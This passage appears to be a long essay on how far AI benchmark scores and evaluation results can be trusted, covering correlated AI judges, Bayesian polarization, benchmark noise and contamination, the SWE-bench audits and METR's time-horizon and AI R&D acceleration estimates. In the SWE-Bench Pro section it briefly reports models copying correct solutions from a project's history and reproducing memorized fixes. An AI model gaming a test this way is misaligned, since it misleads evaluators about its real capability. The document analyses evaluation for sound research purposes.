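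We can work out how much a set of overlapping tests is worth. Suppose n tests measure the same thing with errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If one test's error has variance σ², the average of all n has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent tests would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

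m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty tests with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent tests. The first five are equivalent to about 1.5, so the other fifteen add only about 0.1. However many tests the evaluator adds, the total can't pass 1/r, which here is about 1.7, because averaging reduces the errors specific to each test but not the error they share. Adding one test with unrelated errors would raise the total from 1.6 to 2.6.

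In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the upper bounds on how precise and valuable such information can be "remarkably low".

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to AI models that grade other models' work. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

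Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model provided as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. An analyst who treated the ten ratings as independent would typically have calculated a margin of error 2.7 times too small.

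The r in the formula is the correlation between the tests' errors, not between their scores. Two accurate tests will give similar scores because both measure the same ability. Scores on real benchmarks do tend to rise and fall together, but we can't infer from that alone how correlated their errors are.

### How the same evidence can drive two readers apart

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer publishes a long, reassuring report. Ana trusts the developer and thinks such a report would appear 90% of the time if the model were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous, so her estimate of the danger falls to 8%. Ben thinks developers write their most reassuring reports when they are worried. He puts the chance of such a report at 60% if the model were safe and 90% if it were dangerous, so his estimate rises to 27%. If a second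 such report appears and both treat it as fresh evidence, Ana's estimate falls to 3% and Ben's rises to 36%.

Both readers have followed Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about the source, so each new report from it widens the gap between them. A reader has to actively distrust the source to move the wrong way like this. One who thought the report was worthless, meaning equally likely in either case, would have stayed at 20%.

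*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If they agree on how the evidence bears on the question, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however different their starting points. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white and Bob believes that Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

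In a famous 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Psychologists usually treat this as plain bias, but it could also have been rational. Suppose each reader thinks that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagree with the reader. The reader would then expect studies against their view even if that view were right, and would give more weight to a study in its favour, which most researchers would have reached despite their bias. However, people in the experiment may simply have reasoned badly.

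In the model in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), people who doubt a report take a weighted average of what they would believe if it were true and what they would believe if it were false. In our first example, a reader who was 70% sure that the reported positive result had really happened would end up at 21% rather than 30%. The model also assumes that people trust others less the further apart their beliefs are, so later evidence is less able to resolve an early disagreement.

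Even when readers agree about what the evidence means, their beliefs can move further apart if there is more than one question. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives an example about economic and immigration policy, and the same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose one reader thinks a model is probably weak at hacking and probably weak at biology, with 62.5% on each, while another puts 62.5% on strong for each. A report then establishes that the two skills always go together, so the model is either weak at both or strong at both, but it doesn't show which. The first reader had thought "weak at both" three times as likely as "strong at both", and so moves to 75% on weak for both skills. The second reader, whose odds were the reverse, moves to 75% on strong.

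Bayesians often reply that such differences "wash out" as evidence accumulates, a view that Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* calls a prominent pillar of Bayesian philosophy. But this happens only if the evidence can eventually tell all the possibilities apart. In the example about hacking and biology, a thousand more reports on the link between the two skills would leave both readers at 75%, while one good test of hacking could settle the dispute. Danenberg also cites a 2016 result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz that people can go on disagreeing after endless evidence if they are even slightly unsure how reliable it is.

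A standard Bayesian can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs on average. If Ben expects the next report to make him more suspicious on average, he should be more suspicious already. Real people often can predict this about themselves. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that predictable polarisation is irrational under standard Bayesian assumptions, but argues that we should give up those assumptions.

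### When added doubt is an improvement

A reader is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so if they give 80% to each of a hundred claims, they will be right about eighty times. People are generally not this well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a well-documented tendency to be overconfident, which includes neglecting the chance of a surprise. They suggest that this leads people to underestimate the value of further information, which makes sense because someone who is sure of the answer sees little point in another test.

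More doubt can improve an overconfident reader's predictions. Suppose each prediction is scored by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the reader gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. A reader who says 99% but is right only 80% of the time averages 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit they would get by always saying 50%. If a report leads them to say 80% instead, the entropy of their predictions rises from 0.08 bits to 0.72, and their average score falls to 0.72 bits.

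Doubt can just as easily make a reader's forecasts worse. If the reader who said 99% was right 99% of the time, dropping to 80% would raise their average penalty from 0.08 bits to 0.34. A physician who correctly believed that cigarettes cause cancer, but wavered after reading the tobacco industry's newsletter, became less accurate in the same way.

An overconfident reader's uncertainty can also rise on average, because the theorem's average is calculated from the reader's own probabilities. Suppose a reader gives each of many models a 5% chance of having the dangerous capability, when 40% of them have it. Tests will come back positive 38% of the time, rather than the 13.5% the reader expects, and the reader's average entropy will rise from 0.29 to 0.39 bits after the test. So if reports on the same kind of question keep increasing a reader's doubt on average, and the tests are reliable, the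 reader was probably too confident to begin with.

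## Do benchmark scores measure what readers take them to measure?

Benchmark scores rarely come with an estimate of how often the test is wrong, which readers need in order to judge how much to conclude from a score. A model's score on a coding benchmark depends partly on luck and on many choices by the tester, and the questions may not look much like coding jobs. A score of 90% therefore may not mean that the model can do about nine in ten coding jobs, as a reader will probably assume.

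### How a tester makes a score

GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks, with 198 graduate-level science questions that each have four possible answers. It is the main example in *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other testers' results. Four popular software packages for running the test each word the prompt differently, and only some tell the model to think step by step. They also use different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The score varied about as much when Epoch kept the settings the same.

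The tester's choices matter more when the model has to act as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, changing the scaffolding moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a test with simulated customers varied by 23 percentage points depending only on which programming interface the tester used.

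Testers often run open models through hosting companies, which introduces more errors. Some hosts in Epoch AI's trials cut answers short or returned error messages, which counted as wrong answers. One host didn't receive gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting, so the model did equally well at low, medium and high effort. A reader who saw only those three scores might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

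The tester also decides when the model has to stop. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* allows a million tokens, which are short pieces of text, and requires an answer once the model has used 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, but a model that runs out of tokens just before finishing gets zero, the same score as a model that made no progress.

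A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but testers often use a second AI model to grade longer ones, and the choice of grader can change the score considerably. Automatic marking can also go wrong. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one problem in January 2026 and had to correct scores it had already published. Tier 4, the hardest tier, had only about 50 problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points.

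Finally, the tester turns the marks into one figure by averaging several runs or choosing among them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch's overall index of model capabilities uses each model's best result across effort settings and hosts. This makes sense for finding the limit of what a model can do, but it will overstate how well the model performs as most people use it.

Together, these choices can change a score greatly. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath's problems with a programming tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. Scores on simple tests are usually more stable, and Epoch later found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond matched those of independent testers.

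### How much of a lead is luck?

Even if everyone used the same settings, a model might do well because the benchmark happened to include questions that suited it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the benchmark's makers might have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

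SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, plus or minus 2.6 points.

Suppose one model scores 90% on a 500-question benchmark and another scores 92%. Their standard errors are 1.34 and 1.21 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.34² + 1.21²), or 1.81 points, so the 2-point lead has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points. Two equally good models would score at least 2 points apart about 27% of the time. The benchmark would need roughly 1,600 questions to put a 2-point lead outside the margin of error.

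If both models answered the same questions, however, the scores aren't independent, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. We can get a smaller margin by comparing the models question by question. Suppose their answers to the 500 questions turned out like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 445 | 15 |
| First model wrong | 5 | 35 |

The first model answered 460 of the 500 questions correctly and the second answered 450, so they scored 92% and 90%. Their results differ on only 20 questions, of which the first model got 15 right and the second got 5. The standard error of the difference is √((20/500 − 0.02²)/500), or 0.89 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.7 points. The 2-point lead is therefore probably real. If the results had differed on 42 questions, with the first model right on 26 and the second on 16, the lead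 would still have been 2 points, but the margin would have been 2.5 points and the lead would have been in doubt.

Nobody can do this calculation from the averages in two system cards. Developers would need to publish results for each question, or at least the comparison itself, which is what Miller recommends. Testers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer every question several times. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems, repeated answers cut the standard error of a question-by-question comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025).

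The simple formula can also make a score look too precise. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions based on 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for a real model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error that large would widen a margin of 2.6 points to between 4.4 and 6.6.

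### Do the questions test the right skill?

Adding more questions of the same kind to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't improve validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, one model seemed to be very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Testing it on more X-rays of the original kind would have made its score more precise without revealing this problem.

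Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) retell that case in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. The reviewers, who work at the European Commission's research centre, sort the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak validity, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they chose publications that criticise benchmarks, the review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does. Some of the studies it covers do include counts. One found that, of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten had repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

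For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

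In 27.0% of the papers, researchers also relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't show how well a model handles harder ones.

A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argue that it is, so these figures don't mean that half of all benchmarks are invalid. When two of the experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which are common in system cards and may be better or worse.

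### Contamination and saturation

A valid test can stop being valid after publication if its questions or answers end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, because many benchmarks are on the public internet, where developers also collect training data. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Eriksson and colleagues report that it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. A later study of 30 models found that the developers of only 9 had reported how much their training and test data overlapped.

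Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that leading models all score too near the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. GPQA took unusually long to saturate, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described it as clearly saturated in May 2026.

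Scores near the top of a benchmark's scale have smaller margins of error than scores near the middle, but they can be a less precise measure of a model's ability, because even a much better model could score only slightly higher. On 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points for a score of 50% and 1.2 points for a score of 98%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model of the hardest FrontierMath problems to estimate how precisely scores measure ability. By that estimate, a score of 50% on those problems places an AI model on Epoch's capabilities index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. The post warns readers not to take the exact curves seriously.

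Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive and often difficult to mark. Epoch AI suggests that benchmark makers will have to give up at least one feature that made the old tests convenient, such as short tasks, text-only questions or easy marking. One approach is to use questions nobody has answered. Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark, announced on its *AI in math* page in September 2026, consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August.

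### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has had nearly all of these problems. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Many of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

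Developers soon made this benchmark a standard part of their model releases. In the six months to February 2026, the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the best models still failed at about a fifth of such jobs and that progress was slowing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt both conclusions. The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail.

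The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because a model often failed them. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every task except those would have scored about 84%, close to what the best models were already getting. So flaws in the benchmark may account for most of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score.

But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got all of them to reproduce the original fix or other exact details for some tasks. Unfair tests lowered the scores while memorization raised them,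 and we can't tell from the audit what the scores would have been without either effect.

After the audit, a careful reader would have been less sure how good the models were at programming than a month earlier. They would also have been less likely to be wrong, since their earlier confidence depended on a faulty test. They needed a better test, and OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. In mid-June Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it did so because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history. On 8 July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are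 broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could have scored at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, but by OpenAI's count there were not quite enough of them to explain the score. The model presumably also guessed what some of the unfair tests required, or had seen the answers.

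Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE as 113 problems that human experts have checked, with examples from private code to reduce contamination. These features should make the test more valid, but its smaller size also makes its scores noisier. A model that scores 50% on 113 problems has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

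FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though its questions were mostly private and expert mathematicians had written and checked them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI also found that newer models make it much easier to spot bad questions, so more old scores will probably lose their meaning as models improve.

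### How far benchmarks repeat one another

A reader who distrusts any single benchmark might look at a dozen, but how much this helps depends on whether they measure different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same skill should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with one another more than with tests of other skills (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks generally do well on the first check and poorly on the second.

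Epoch's capabilities index depends on this agreement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a single number for capability, C, and each benchmark a single number for difficulty, D. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

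Ho and colleagues assumed a single scale for simplicity, but they say that capability isn't really one number. For example, Anthropic's Claude models have tended to do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall index predicts, which matters to someone choosing a model for either task.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the idea on newer models, using a July copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Twelve benchmarks had scores for the same 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. In a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

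Four of the twelve benchmarks were supposed to measure economically useful work, such as professional tasks or handling customers, but they didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. A plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in these four, and a three-factor summary predicted 81%. So a single average misses some of the information in the twelve benchmarks, but not very much.

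Much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. The first factor followed release date fairly closely, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Someone choosing between two models from the same month can't rely on that trend, so small differences between benchmarks may matter more to them. When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to show how much of the drop was real.

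Safety benchmarks can have the same problem. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular ones, including tests of ethics and truthfulness, were highly correlated with general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", or presenting a more capable model as a safer one. Eriksson and colleagues note the possible reply that safety and capability are largely entwined, but a more capable model can also do more harm. The benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied also include GPQA, a science exam, so it isn't surprising that some of the scores tracked capability. Still, a developer that improves its score on one of these tests hasn't necessarily done any safety work.

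A system card with twelve high scores therefore gives a reader far fewer than twelve separate reasons to be impressed. We can't work out how many from the 0.79 figure, because it is the correlation between scores, not between errors.

### What flawed scores can still show

Many of these faults matter less for comparing models than for judging how good one model is. An impossible question lowers every model's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Zhu cites an index built from benchmark scores that ranked models almost identically with and without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (a rank correlation of 0.998). Contamination can still change the order when scores are close, since some models may have seen more of the answers than others. Differences in scaffolds can also change the order when scores are close.

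Large gains are also hard to attribute entirely to flaws in a benchmark. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, those tasks would account for only about 30 points. The other 27 must have come from sound tasks. Models could have copied or memorized some of those answers, but they would have had to do so on many tasks to produce a gain that large. On FrontierMath, every model scored below 2% when the benchmark came out in November 2024, and by June 2026 one model had reached about 88% on its hardest tier, according to Digital Applied (2026).

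It is harder to tell from benchmarks whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Models that reason at length before answering improved about two to three times as fast as models that don't. The fourth, from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

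Three of the four measures show a speed-up, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because they overlap. Epoch AI's capabilities index currently includes METR's time horizons and several of the tests behind the mathematics score. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest. They are good evidence of a speed-up in those subjects, but much weaker evidence about work that is difficult to mark.

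## What can a reader conclude when published results disagree?

Published figures for how much AI speeds up software work and AI research range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. All of them date from 2025 and 2026. Many can be true at once because they cover different years, companies or quantities, but some do contradict each other.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The longest series of results comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

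METR first pays people to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. According to Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, the original set had 170 tasks. There were 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that mostly take between a minute and five hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. We can write the curve as

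p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with 12-hour jobs. If b is 0.6, the model will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks up to about 70 minutes long. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 hour and 10 minutes as the 80% horizon of the most advanced model at the time. A reader who saw that figure beside a 50% horizon of several hours could easily think that two evaluators disagreed.

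When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. On 20 November 2026 METR reported the same tenfold pace, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, so growth had not yet slowed.

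### What happened when the tasks ran short

In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model at the top of that range would be more than a year ahead of one at the bottom.

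The interval was so wide because METR can't estimate the upper limit of a model's ability without tasks that the model fails. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration during those months was real.

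METR's interval widened as it ran short of long tasks, so anyone who looked at it could see that the estimate had become less certain. The margin of error on an ordinary saturated benchmark doesn't show that the test has become too easy. METR needed longer tasks, but it pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it.

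METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Results were weaker where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour horizon doesn't apply to them.

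The human times are also disputed. When METR compared people on problems from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired. Witkin argues that the outsiders' times are inflated, and that this inflates the horizons. The usual reply is that this doesn't affect the trend. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

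Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform. Experts may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make real growth slower than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested part of this by redoing the analysis under different assumptions about error in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one plausible systematic error moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. For now, readers can trust the growth rate more than any particular model's horizon.

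### The trial that found a slowdown

A time horizon doesn't measure whether AI saves anyone time. METR tested that directly in early 2025 with a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

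The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took them about 71 minutes, but they thought it took 48.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and AI probably helps less when a developer already knows the code well. But the result is compatible with METR's own time horizons. A model that can do half of the hour-long tasks in a test, where the instructions are complete and a computer checks the answer, may still hinder developers on a large project with many unwritten standards.

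METR then ran a follow-up study, and by February 2026 it had concluded that newer models do speed developers up materially and that its trial design no longer worked. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the study, the trial will show no saving.

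Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. A developer working this way might take longer on each task but finish more tasks in a day, so time per task no longer measured how much AI sped up their work. METR thinks the actual speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

People who quote the 19% figure as evidence about current tools are therefore mistaken, but the finding about the developers' beliefs is still useful. Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them, and this trial is a good reason to discount the answers. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research showing that such answers are poorly calibrated.

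### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

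The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities.

Both statements can be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI can do much of the work while progress continues at its old rate. A lab can also release models more often without improving them any faster. But "a major factor" is vague, and a measured trend supports the October report, so the report should count for more than the interview.

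On 5 November METR published a much more dramatic result about another company, Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

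Readers can see only part of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Full publication might therefore not have narrowed the range of 1.3 to 3 by much, but it would have let other people check whether they read the evidence as METR did. The figure of "about twice as fast" rests partly on a measurement that outsiders can examine and partly on METR's word. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. A reader who trusts METR should give its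 word some weight.

### Several trends from one set of scores

Most of what outsiders can examine is a chart of AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR estimated that since October 2025 AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

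Analysts disagree even about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models count against that reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the chart using different subsets of the models and preferred a compromise, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

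The forecast for next year depends heavily on which interpretation is right. AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. Over the next year, we should expect another 29 points if the whole change was a lasting acceleration, 15 if it was all a one-time jump, and about 25 on dprkay's reading.

The best-known demonstration of how much such choices can matter comes from social science. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues then recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, and these decisions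 explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

If only one of those teams had published, readers would have seen one estimate with an ordinary margin of error, and many would have thought the question fairly settled. That margin covers sampling error, but not the chance that an equally competent team would have analysed the data differently. The other 72 analyses made the answer look much less certain, but the uncertainty was already there. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is useful in a similar way because a reader who saw only the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have ruled out the possibility that little had changed.

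Reanalysis doesn't always add to doubt. When ErnestScribbler varied the analysis of the doubling time of METR's horizons, the answer stayed almost unchanged, whereas Breznau's teams had a broader question and a lot of freedom in how to answer it. But people can only reanalyse the data they can get. ErnestScribbler asked METR for more data to test the remaining bias, and dprkay had to work from the few scores that Anthropic allowed METR to show.

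### Which of the disagreements are real?

| Evidence | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Early 2025 | Time experienced developers took per task | 19% longer with AI |
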